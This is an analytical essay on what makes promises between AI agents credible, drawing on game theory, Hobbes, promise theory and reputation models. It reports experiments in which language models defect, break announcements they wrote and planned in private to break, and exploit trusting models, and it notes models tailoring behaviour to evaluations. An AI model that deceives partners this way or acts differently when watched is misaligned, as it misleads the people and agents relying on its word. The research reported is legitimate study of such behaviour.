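# Reputation and Enforcement in Commitments between AI Agents

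## What can stand behind a promise between agents

An AI agent is software that chooses actions, today usually with a language model, and carries them out on someone's behalf. Its operator is the person or firm that runs it and gains or loses from what it does. Agents with different operators have begun to buy things for each other and hand each other work, and in doing so they make promises about prices, delivery dates and spending limits. Such a promise is a message, and whether anyone should rely on it depends on what stands behind it. Game theorists and political philosophers studied this question long before AI agents existed.

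Suppose agent A, which belongs to one firm, needs computing capacity for a few hours, and agent B, which belongs to another, is good at finding it cheaply. A lets B buy with A's money, and B promises to stay within $500. But B's operator collects a fee on whatever B buys, so it earns more if B spends $700, and A's firm pays the extra $200.

A can rely on B's disposition, B's reputation, or enforcement. B may be disposed to stay under a limit it has agreed to, because its developers trained it that way or its operator told it to. B's reputation is what others believe about B from its past conduct and use in deciding whether to deal with it. If B overspends and others find out, its operator loses later business. Enforcement is any arrangement that makes a breach impossible or attaches a penalty to it beyond the lost business, such as a payment card that declines any charge past $500 or a deposit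 that B's operator forfeits if B overspends. A promise is a commitment when at least one of these supports gives A a reason to rely on it.

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) divides the options more finely. It compares six bases of trust in the design of agent protocols: credentials that a third party vouches for, an agent's own claims about itself, cryptographic proof of what it did, a stake it can lose, its reputation, and technical constraints on what it can do. Stakes and constraints are both forms of enforcement. Credentials, claims and proofs mostly supply information about what B is or what B did, and A still needs some reason to think that B will behave. Hu and Rong conclude that none of the six is enough alone. For instance, an agent with an excellent record can still be manipulated by another agent halfway through a task.

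### Why the problem is hard between organisations

If B were A's own sub-agent, A would hardly need anything to stand behind B's promise, because A's operator could read B's instructions, watch its logs, rewrite its software or take the card away. The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists the choices open to an agent with a task: do it alone, pass it to a sub-agent whose capabilities are fully known, pass it to an outside agent that has already earned trust, or pass it to a stranger. The expected cost and the confidence differ for each choice. With an outside agent, A gives up nearly all the control it would have over a sub-agent.

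A cannot see B's internal workings, by design. Many agents talk to each other over A2A (Agent2Agent), an open standard that Google launched in April 2025. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, which means that agents work together using the capabilities they declare and the messages they exchange, without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. This is reasonable, since firms want to protect their intellectual property. O'Reilly's guide to A2A adds that an agent may choose to reveal some of its reasoning. However, A still receives anything B reveals as a message from B.

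According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the A2A standard, and it runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. The foundation hosts A2A, so it has an interest in making the standard sound established. The first stable version, from March 2026, added signatures to the "agent card", the document that describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A signature helps A verify who B is, but not predict what B will do with the money. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) makes the same point about the certificates that secure ordinary websites, which authenticate a domain but not the conduct of whoever runs it. It also finds that the existing agent protocols cover communication but not trust.

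A also cannot change B's software or the instructions that B's operator gave it. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to a party with different motives that may put its own ends first or withhold information. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their own users, although they cite experiments in which models tailored their behaviour to an evaluation. They expect this to change entirely once agents act for many different people and firms whose objectives the other side does not know. A is in that position, because B serves someone else and can overspend while remaining loyal to them.

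Opacity also makes it hard to tell why a failure happened. If the bill comes to $700, B may have decided to ignore the limit or may have misread a price in another currency. Tomašev and colleagues observe that A would have trouble telling incompetence from malice here, and a careless partner probably calls for a different response than a dishonest one.

### The standard example

Suppose A and B meet in rounds. In each round, A decides whether to deal with B, and if A does, B decides whether to keep its promise. B earns 2 if it keeps the promise, 3 if it breaks it, and 1 if nobody deals with B. A earns 2 if B keeps the promise, 0 if B breaks it, and 1 if A stays away.

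| What happens | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| A deals, B keeps its promise | 2 | 2 |
| A deals, B breaks its promise | 0 | 3 |
| A does not deal | 1 | 1 |

If A and B meet only once and A deals, B gets 2 by keeping its promise and 3 by cheating, so it cheats. A can predict this, and it stays away because dealing would bring it 0 and staying away brings 1. Both end up with 1, instead of the 2 each would have got if B had made a promise and kept it. B would be better off if it were unable to cheat, because then A would deal with it.

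Game theorists call this a trust game. One side decides whether to expose itself, and the other decides whether to honour the trust. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works through a version in which an investor and a trustee choose at the same moment. If the investor invests, the trustee gets 10 by sharing the returns and 20 by keeping them. If the investor doesn't, the trustee gets 2 by being willing to share and 4 by being unwilling. Sharing is worse for the trustee in both cases, so it is a strictly dominated option, and a player who cares only about the payoffs will not choose it. The investor can therefore rule out sharing, and then does better by not investing, which yields 4, than by investing, which yields 0.

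The prisoner's dilemma is a better-known related game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the *CoopEval* version, both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0), so both defect and get 1 each. The payoffs are the same as in the standard example, but now both players are tempted to defect. This game fits the $500 case better if A could cheat too, say by refusing to pay B's fee once the capacity has arrived.

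A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the one-round example, "A stays away, and B would break its promise if A dealt" is an equilibrium. A would drop from 1 to 0 by dealing, and B would gain nothing by deciding to keep its promise, since A isn't dealing with it. "A deals and B keeps its promise" is not an equilibrium, because B can gain an extra 1 by breaking its promise.

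All of this assumes that B cares only about its payoff and that A knows this. Suppose instead that A thinks B will keep its promise with probability *p*. Dealing then earns A 2*p* on average and staying away earns 1, so A should deal whenever *p* is above one half. If A had good evidence that six in ten agents like B were honest by disposition, dealing would earn A 1.2 on average, and it could deal without reputation or enforcement. But such evidence is hard to get about a stranger whose workings A cannot inspect.

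Evidence from language models is not encouraging on this point. In a study published in April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B through four games of this type, including the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. In a single round with nothing to support cooperation, the recent models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Some of that cooperation had little to do with goodwill, since in a few cases GPT-4o worked out which move was dominant but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". The average score across the models was 0.072, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

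The researchers had instructed each model to maximise its own points, so the experiment shows that the models can find the selfish move and will play it for an operator who wants it, but not what they would do if their instructions asked for fair dealing or left the question open. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, A has no say in B's instructions. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that even the designer of the platform where agents meet may have little control over what the agents are trying to achieve.

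Another worry about relying on disposition is that, if agents met only once, operators who chose them by their earnings would weed out the trusting ones. GPT-4o scored about −0.13 in these one-round games, worse than if everybody had defected, because the other models took advantage of it. When the researchers simulated a population in which users drift towards whichever model earns more, GPT-4o disappeared and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021.

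Most business is repeated, so agents also have to consider later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round compared with this one. The standard example sets δ at 0.8, so a payoff of 2 counts as 1.6 today if it comes in the next round and as 1.28 if it comes in the round after that. One can also read δ as the chance that there is a next round. *CoopEval* uses it this way in its repeated games, where play continues after each round with probability 0.8. Games then last five rounds on average, and no agent can be sure that the current round is the last. If B knew that it was, B would take its 3, as in the one-round game. When there may be more rounds, B has to weigh the extra 1 from a breach today against what it would lose later as a result.

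### Hobbes and the Fool

Thomas Hobbes worried about the same calculation in *Leviathan* (1651). He uses "covenant" for an agreement that leaves at least one party to perform later. In the part titled *Of Common-Wealth*, he writes that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words", where the sword is a power to enforce them. He argues in an earlier chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, that the punishment must be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking the covenant. In the standard example that benefit is 1, so if B were certain to be punished, the penalty would have to be greater than 1.

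The same chapter also contains a very different argument. Hobbes imagines a Fool who accepts that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them, but who asks why reason should forbid people from breaking a covenant when doing so benefits them. Hobbes does not count mutual promises as covenants if neither side has performed and neither has any security that the other will. He limits his answer to cases where a power can compel performance or where one party has already done its part. The $500 case is of the second kind, because A has already given B the use of its money.

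Hobbes answers that a breach must be judged by what one could foresee, so a lucky outcome does not make a reckless breach reasonable. The Fool could foresee losing his allies, and Hobbes thinks nobody survives without allies in a world without a common power. Someone who breaks a covenant has declared that he finds it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. An alliance will take him in or keep him only "by the error of them that receive him", and he cannot sensibly count on such errors.

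This is an argument from reputation, although people usually quote Hobbes in favour of enforcement. *Reason and Justice* (2024), an article on the passage, reports that commentators have found the reply surprisingly vague and traces the vagueness to a tension that Hobbes never resolved. One problem is that breaking a covenant declares something about the breaker only if others find out, so the reply does not really answer a more careful Fool who cheats only when he expects to get away with it. The stakes are also much higher in Hobbes's version, where the outcast perishes. If every other agent shuns B, its operator earns 1 a round instead of 2, a loss it can survive and may accept for a large enough gain. For the reply to work on B, other agents have to hear about the $700 bill and recognise B when it next seeks work, and B's operator has to want that work more than it wanted the fee.

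## What a bare promise does

Suppose B promises to stay within $500 and nothing backs the promise. Nobody else will ever learn what B spent, no card limit or deposit holds B to it, and A knows nothing about B's disposition. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. A bare promise has an effect in some situations but not in others, even though an honest agent and a cheat can both make it. People also keep bare promises more often than their payoffs would suggest.

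### What counts as a promise

Mark Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004 to describe software agents that run without central control. Bergstra and Burgess (2019), in *Promise Theory*, define a promise as an intention that an agent declares to some audience. In an earlier paper, *A static Theory of Promises* (2008), they describe a promise as having a promiser, a promisee, a body that specifies what is promised and how much, and a scope, which is everyone who knows about the promise. In the $500 case, B is the promiser, A is the promisee, and the body is "buy computing capacity and spend at most $500". If B sends the message privately, the scope is just A and B.

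Under the definition, B only has to appear to have the intention. If B says $500 while planning to spend $700, it has still made a promise, though a deceptive one. The definition suits A's position because A can see B's message but not its plan.

Predictions, commands, obligations and contracts can use the same words as a promise. If a market analyst tells A that the capacity will cost less than $500, that is a prediction, because the analyst has no part in making it come true. If A tells B to spend no more than $500, that is a command, and B has promised nothing until it agrees. *Promise Theory* uses "obligation" to mean a demand with a penalty for ignoring it. Like a tax, an obligation can fall on an agent that never promised anything. A contract is an exchange of promises that both sides accept, usually enforceable in court. B promises to stay within the limit, A promises to pay the fee,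 and if either fails, the other's operator can sue.

Bergstra and Burgess think one can describe what B promised, and how far it reduces A's uncertainty, without settling what B owes. They accept that promises can create obligations, but reject the view of some philosophers that a promise is nothing more than a way of creating one. Burgess (2026), in *Quantitative Promise Theory*, calls a promise "neither a guarantee, nor an obligation". Separating promises from obligations seems useful for software, because B's statement can inform A even if the idea of owing something has no effect on B. But it leaves out that the other side has a complaint when someone breaks a promise, which is what people usually care about.

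Promise theory rests on one rule, which Burgess states in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026): "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." B can promise to stop buying at $500. It can't promise that a supplier will offer enough capacity at that price, since that is up to the supplier. At most, B can promise to fill the order within $500 if the supplier honours its quote, and it should then tell A that it is relying on the quote.

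An offer has no effect until the other side accepts it, and Burgess treats acceptance as a promise too. If B offers capacity at any hour and A accepts only the afternoon, they have agreed on the afternoon. He contrasts promises with impositions, which are attempts to induce behaviour in an agent that has not agreed to it. His example is throwing a ball to someone without arranging it first. The other person may not be looking and has no particular reason to catch it. Likewise, A's order to stay under $500 changes little unless B has agreed to take such orders. Each agent also judges for itself whether the other kept a promise, so A and B can honestly disagree about whether a bill of $490 plus tax is within the limit.

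### Who answers for a broken promise

An agent is "downstream" of another when it receives what the other delivers. Under Burgess's Downstream Principle, the receiving agent has the final say over the outcome, since it can reject what arrives or look elsewhere. Burgess also draws the stronger conclusion that if a provider breaks its promise, the receiver has only its own policy to blame, because it could have lined up a second provider or planned for the failure.

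This is sound advice for A but hard to accept as an account of responsibility. A's firm pays the extra $200 while B's operator collects a larger fee, and telling A to blame itself gives B no reason to behave differently next time. However, Burgess limits the claim by tying A's responsibility to its freedom to get the service elsewhere and leaving moral blame to norms and law. If B is the only agent that can find the capacity in time, the principle is much weaker.

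*An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (1999), by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, gives the creditor a larger role. It treats a promise as creating a social commitment, which works like a debt. B, the debtor, owes A, the creditor, a filled order for at most $500. B discharges the debt by delivering within the limit. B can also cancel the debt, though the community's rules may impose a penalty. Only A can release B, for instance by writing that the job is urgent and $700 is fine. B can delegate the debt to another agent, and A can assign its claim to someone else.

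When the bill arrives at $700, in promise theory A and B each make their own assessment, whereas Singh would look at the record of messages. If A released B beforehand, there is no breach, but if B cancelled on its own, A has a grievance and perhaps a claim to compensation. This doesn't require knowing what B intended, which is an advantage when A can't inspect B. With no reputation or enforcement, however, B can leave its obligation unmet indefinitely and face no consequences, so A may have no reason to rely on a social commitment in Singh's sense.

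### When talk is believable

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gives the standard analysis of cheap talk, in which one side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose only B knows how much capacity A's job needs, and the amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A wants to buy exactly that amount. B earns a fee on purchases, so it wants A to buy a small amount *b* more than the job needs. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between what A buys and what that side wants A to buy.

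If *b* is 0, B can tell the truth and A can believe it. If *b* is a quarter or more, A can learn nothing from B's messages in equilibrium. In between, A can believe B only when B is vague. With *b* at 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". A then buys the middle of the range it hears, 0.15 or 0.65. When the job needs exactly 0.3, B would like A to buy 0.4, and both purchases miss that by 0.25, so B is indifferent. B prefers the low message for any smaller job and the high message for any larger one, so it has no reason to lie. If A expected an exact figure, B would have a reason to lie, and would add 0.1 to everything. There is also always an equilibrium in which B's messages carry no information and A ignores them.

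B's promise to A is a message about what B will do. *Cheap Talk* (Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, 1996) describes two properties that make such a message credible. It is self-committing if B would want to carry it out once A believes it. It is self-signalling if B would want A to believe it only when B intends to carry it out.

Suppose agents A and B share a job, and each can work either five hours or none. Each earns 3 points for every hour worked by whichever agent works less, and loses 2 points for every hour it works itself.

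| | B works | B idles |
|---|---|---|
| A works | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns −10, B earns 0 |
| A idles | A earns 0, B earns −10 | A earns 0, B earns 0 |

Both agents working is an equilibrium, and so is both idling. A should work only if it thinks the probability *p* that B will work is above two thirds, because 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*) is positive only then. Without a message from B, A might reasonably stay idle. If B announces that it will work, and A believes this and works, B earns 5 by working and 0 by idling, so the promise is self-committing. B also has nothing to gain by fooling A, because if it planned to idle, it would earn 0 whatever A did. The announcement can therefore move both agents from 0 to 5 even if there is no penalty for breaking it.

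Small changes in the payoffs weaken this. In a common version of the game called the stag hunt, both agents earn 5 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator earns 0. A promise to cooperate is still self-committing. But an agent that plans to defect now also wants its partner to believe the promise, because it earns 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 otherwise. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the partner therefore learns nothing from the promise. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but still expect talk to help in such a game.

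B's promise in the standard example has neither property. Once A believes it and deals, B earns 3 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. A B that means to cheat also wants to be believed, because it earns 3 if A deals and only 1 if A stays away. Suppose A thinks four in ten agents like B are honest. If only honest agents promised, A could safely deal with any agent that did, so every cheat would promise too. Hearing the promise would then leave A's estimate at four in ten. Dealing would earn A 0.8 on average, so A should stay away.

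### Why people keep promises that nothing enforces

People do not behave this way. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested a game very close to the standard example. Player A could stay out, which gave both players $5. If A went in, player B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B $10. It gave A $12, or nothing if the die came up one. If A received nothing, A therefore couldn't be sure that B had cheated. The players played once and anonymously, so B had no reputation to protect.

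Without messages, fewer than half of the B players chose to roll. When B could first send A a written note, about two thirds did, and more A players went in. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt. They argue that B knows a promise raises A's expectations and dislikes disappointing A.

Christoph Vanberg suspected a simpler motive, that people dislike breaking their own word. The two explanations are hard to separate because a promise usually changes A's expectations as well as putting B's word at stake. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), he separated them by switching partners. Pairs of players exchanged messages, and then some of the players who had to decide learned that they had a new partner. They could read any promise the new partner had already received from someone else. The new partner didn't know about the switch and still expected that promise to be kept.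 People kept their own promises considerably more often than a stranger's. If guilt about expectations were the only motive, the two rates should have been about the same.

A bare promise can work between people because many of them are inclined to keep their word. Whether an AI agent is similarly inclined is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the model and its instructions.

### Announcements that researchers wrote for the models

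*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang et al., April 2026) reports tests of nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each model played six one-round games in groups of three to five. A prompt told the model what it and the others had "publicly announced", then asked for its actual move. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

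Many of these departures hurt nobody. Models departed from their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense. Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures and rate how aware each model seemed of going back on its announcement. Most models received mostly low ratings, because their reasoning either left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. The researchers conclude that the main problem is unreflective pursuit of payoffs, more than deliberate deceit.

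These models probably did not break promises, though. The researchers wrote the announcements so that every model would face the same situations, and by Burgess's rule nobody else can make a model's promises for it. The nearest category in Bergstra and Burgess's classification is an "indifferent" promise, which the speaker has no intention either to keep or to break. The prompt also told each model to maximise its own payout.

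The results for the Diner's Dilemma support this doubt. In this game, diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person eating it and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. In a group of three, switching to the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 2 to their share of the bill, so a diner is better off ordering it whatever the others order. The researchers assigned each agent an announcement, and half the time it was the cheap dish. An agent that ignored its announcement and always ordered the expensive dish would therefore count as breaking its promise half the time. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano departed from their announcements in exactly 50% of scenarios at every group size.

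The Public Goods game gives a similar result. Each player has five tokens and does best by contributing none, whatever the others do. The assigned announcement could be any number from 0 to 5, so an agent that ignored it and always kept its tokens would break it five times in six. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the larger Qwen3 model all broke it at that rate, 83%. This would be expected if they ignored the announcement, which would also explain why their reasoning seldom mentioned breaking it.

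Other models did respond to the announcement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from it in 42% to 49% of the Public Goods scenarios, while the smaller Qwen3 model always contributed the number in its prompt. That could be fidelity to the announcement or just a habit of repeating a number it has seen.

Shi and colleagues argue that models that abandon an assigned announcement would probably also abandon one of their own. Vanberg's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since his subjects kept their own promises more often than promises someone else had made. The 56.6% figure is therefore better evidence of how models treat announcements assigned to them than of how often they break their own promises.

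### Announcements that models made themselves

The same group removed this problem in a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026). They put GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 into groups of five for ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement, and then chose its move. The agents then saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Those ratings were included in the next round's planning prompt.

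How often the agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. In groups made up of a single model, GPT ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%, Claude from 0% to 61.9% and Llama from about 10% to 98.6%. (Shi and colleagues write that one model covers the whole range from 0% to 98.6%, but their results put the lowest figure with Claude and the highest with Llama.)

Claude's 0% came in the Weakest Link game, a version of the earlier joint job in which five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5. The Claude agents delivered the effort they announced in every round and earned 5 each, the most possible. By Farrell and Rabin's reasoning, talk should work in this game, but GPT agents earned only 0.62 on average, even though they did what they announced about 85% of the time.

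Pooled over all the single-model groups, agents had written down a plan to break their announcement beforehand in about four in five breaches. GPT was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone suffers. Only 4.5% of its breaches there appeared in the private plan, so it mostly decided to break its announcement after hearing the others. The planning prompt told agents to maximise their outcome, and it asked separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have encouraged a gap between the two. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the move. Even so, these agents chose their own words and often planned to act against them, so "broken promises" is a much better label here.

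Repetition often made the agents more honest without making them more cooperative. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and 6% in the second, but by then they had started to announce that they would order the expensive dish. Their average payoff stayed at about 2, which is what each player earns when everyone orders it. In the Public Goods game, GPT's breach rate fell from 97% to 5%, but its earnings ended at 5.03, almost the same as when nobody contributes. Claude also became more honest in that game, but its earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50.

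Llama's behaviour in the Diner's Dilemma is harder to judge. Its agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one.

| Groups of one model, Diner's Dilemma | Announcements broken | Usual order | Average payoff | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Expensive | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | Expensive | 2.00 | 2.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | Cheap | 2.99 | 1.07 |

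The Llama agents were deceiving each other nearly all the time under the definition of a deceptive promise, since they announced one action while planning another. But they announced selfish actions and took generous ones, and they earned almost the maximum of 3 that a group can share equally. In Singh's terms, any creditor would gladly have released them from their commitments, just as A would hardly object if B said it would probably spend $700 and then spent $450.

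Llama's 98.6% breach rate in the El Farol game looks just as harmless. Going to the bar is worthwhile only if fewer than half of the agents go, and the payoffs show that the Llama agents nearly always stayed at home after announcing that they would go. So A can't tell from a breach rate alone whether it would lose anything by dealing with an agent.

False warnings can still do damage. In the standard example, if B announced that it meant to overspend, A would stay away, and both would get 1 instead of 2. False warnings may also reduce trust. The Llama agents treated each other well in every round but gave each other the lowest trust ratings of the three models, close to the score that means "will definitely defect/lie".

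Shi and colleagues also mixed different models in the same game, and some earned much less than others. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma earned 0.82 a round while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing the others. The researchers attribute this to Llama treating announcements as binding and ordering the cheap dish when the others say they will, whereas GPT and Claude treat announcements as nonbinding. They conclude that firms should test such combinations before deploying them.

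The practical advice seems right, but the explanation fits the numbers poorly. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish in practically every round, and that Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. Yet the Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements, so they must usually have announced the expensive dish. The GPT agents broke 79% of theirs, and against them Llama ordered the cheap dish in only about three rounds in ten. If Llama lost money because it believed false promises, it should have ordered the cheap dish more often against the GPT agents than against the Claude agents. A simpler explanation is that Llama often orders the cheap dish whatever the others say. Neither explanation accounts for why the gap reversed when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, and Llama earned 2.85 more.

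Mixed groups of Claude and GPT had no such gap. Both models began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but by the fourth round both truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0 as they learned to predict each other, but their payoffs stayed at 2.

### Whether talk makes agents steadier

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) reports more favourable results for bare messages. Pairs of small open models played ten rounds of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, with and without a one-sentence message before each move. The models were versions of Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 with seven to nine billion parameters. Agents switched their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of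 the time with them. Messages also raised joint cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game, even in the prisoner's dilemma, where, in theory, a message gives a selfish agent no reason to cooperate.

Part of this effect arises because two of the models behave strangely without messages. More than nine in ten Qwen agents switched their move in every round when they had no messages, even in a game where one move is always better. Messages cut switching by 83 points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon. The effect did not always depend on the message's content. In replays of recorded games, the partner's real message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 13 points, and unrelated text reduced it by 7. For Falcon, unrelated text worked about as well as the real message.

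These results don't contradict the high breach rates in the July experiment, because Lorè and colleagues used much smaller models and counted how often an agent repeated its last move, without checking whether the move matched the message. By that measure, an agent that promised to stay within $500 but spent $700 in every round would be perfectly stable.

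## How reputation gives a reason to keep promises

If an agent overspends in every round, its customers can at least predict that and act on it. A will see the bills and stop dealing with B, and other firms may do the same if they hear about them. Other firms can learn what B is like from its record, which helps them even if B never thinks about its record. B is also punished by losing business, and the prospect of that loss can keep B honest even when everyone knows that B cares only about money.

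In *Lecture 9* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) distinguishes models of repeated games from models of reputation. In the first, players cooperate because they expect rewards or punishments later. In the second, a player has a hidden type, and its reputation is what others believe about that type. In *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009), Bergstra and Burgess define trust as one agent's expectation that another will keep a promise, and reputation as what trust becomes when agents pass it around a network. They warn that neither contains enough information for a reliable estimate of how trustworthy an agent is, so each agent still has to decide how much another's good record should count.

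### Losing later business

Suppose A deals with B until B breaks a promise, and never again after that. In the standard example, a breach then gains B 1 now (3 instead of 2) and costs it 1 in each round to come (1 instead of 2). With a discount factor of δ, those later losses are worth

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

B has no reason to break its promise as long as this sum is at least 1, which requires δ ≥ 1/2. At the standard δ of 0.8, the sum is 4. B then gets a total of 10 if it keeps every promise and 7 if it breaks one.

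A's threat to stay away must also be believable. It is, because after a breach B expects no more business whatever it does, so it would cheat again if A came back. A therefore does best to stay away, and the two strategies form an equilibrium without a court or deposit.

People also cooperate more when future rounds are likely, though less completely than the formula suggests. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* (2005), the economist Pedro Dal Bó had people play the prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory. They cooperated 9% of the time in one-round games and 38% of the time when each round had a three-in-four chance of leading to another.

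Some breaches are never discovered. A can easily see a $700 bill, but if B also promised to buy from the cheapest supplier, A may never learn that B took a commission from a more expensive one. Let *q* be the chance that a breach becomes known, and suppose that all of B's possible partners then hear of it. B's expected loss is *q*δ/(1 − δ), and the promise holds if this loss is at least 1. At δ = 0.8, *q* must be at least 0.25. The threshold is the same if B plans to cheat in every round until somebody finds out.

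Reputation does not protect A when B would gain enough by cheating. At δ = 0.8, B has at most 4 in future business to lose, so the fear of losing it deters only breaches that gain B 4 or less, or 2 or less if the chance of discovery is one half. Suppose that after a year of small orders, A trusts B with an order on which B could gain 10 by cheating. B's good record is weak evidence that it will keep this promise, because a selfish B would have built up the same record while the orders were small. A can keep each order small compared with the business still to come, or find another way to secure the large one.

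A last round that both sides know about weakens the reason to keep promises even more. Suppose A's arrangement with B ends after 20 rounds. In round 20 B has no later business to lose, so it will cheat, and A will stay away. But then B has nothing to lose in round 19 either, since A will stay away in round 20 regardless. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument fails if each round only has some chance of being the last, because B then always has possible later business to lose.

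### What a record tells the next partner

The economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store that faces a new competitor in one town after another. Fighting a competitor costs the store 1 and giving in costs it nothing, so it gives in to the competitor in the last town. The same reasoning then applies to the town before that, and so on back to the first, so the store never fights. Selten called this a paradox, because if the store had fought the first hundred competitors, the next one would surely hesitate.

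Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by supposing that competitors think there is a small chance the store enjoys fighting. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight too, because giving in once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy fighting. In their worked example, competitors initially put that chance at one in ten, and they stay out until only three towns remain, however many there were at the start. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the same idea in a companion article in the same issue of the journal.

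Reputation can give an agent a reason to be honest as well as tough. Suppose B meets a new partner in each of 20 rounds, every partner can see B's whole record, and the first partner thinks there is a 1/10 chance that B is an agent that always keeps its word. A selfish B would cheat in the last round, so the partner should deal then only if it thinks that chance is above 1/2. One round earlier, anything above 1/4 is enough, because even a selfish B will sometimes keep its promise in order to look honest in the last round. The required chance keeps halving with each earlier round, to 1/8 in the third-to-last and 1/16 in the fourth-to-last. Since 1/10 is between 1/16 and 1/8, a selfish B keeps every promise in the first 16 rounds, and its partners are sure to deal with it in the first 17.

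When there is no known last round and players are patient enough, almost any pattern that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. Game theorists call this the folk theorem. At δ = 0.8, A and B could deal honestly in every round. They could also deal honestly only in every second round, with A staying away in between because it expects B to cheat then. Or they could repeat the one-round outcome forever, with A always staying away because it expects B to cheat. This last pattern is an equilibrium at every value of δ. Honest dealing can therefore last when δ ≥ 1/2, but it may never start.

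Uncertainty about a player's type can narrow the range of equilibrium payoffs. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) studied a patient player that meets a series of short-term partners. If the partners see any chance that this player is committed to the strategy it would most like to be known for, then in every equilibrium it earns close to what that commitment would bring.

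The reason, as Wolitzky explains, is that partners can be surprised only a limited number of times. Suppose partners see how B behaves in every round and start out believing there is a 0.1 probability that it always keeps its word. If a partner expects B to cheat more often than not and B keeps its promise, Bayes' rule at least doubles that probability. It can rise from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8, but it can't double again because it can't exceed 1. So if B always keeps its promises, it can lose at most three rounds to partners who expect it to cheat, and those losses matter little if B is patient.

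The standard example does not quite fit this result, because A moves first. If A stays away, nobody sees whether B would have kept its promise, and the estimate of B stays at 0.1 forever. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying for games of this sort. A new agent that nobody hires can't build a reputation, however patient it is, so it may have to do its first jobs at a discount or at its own risk.

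A good reputation may not last, either. Wolitzky describes a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) for partners who observe behaviour imperfectly. A selfish agent with an excellent reputation can cheat occasionally because its partners will blame chance, but over a long enough time these lapses gradually destroy its reputation. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), partners see only a limited part of an agent's past, and an agent whose visible record is clean always exploits the next partner. It then rebuilds its record and exploits another. An agent marketplace that deletes old ratings could have this problem, since a clean recent record would be a poor predictor of how an agent will behave next.

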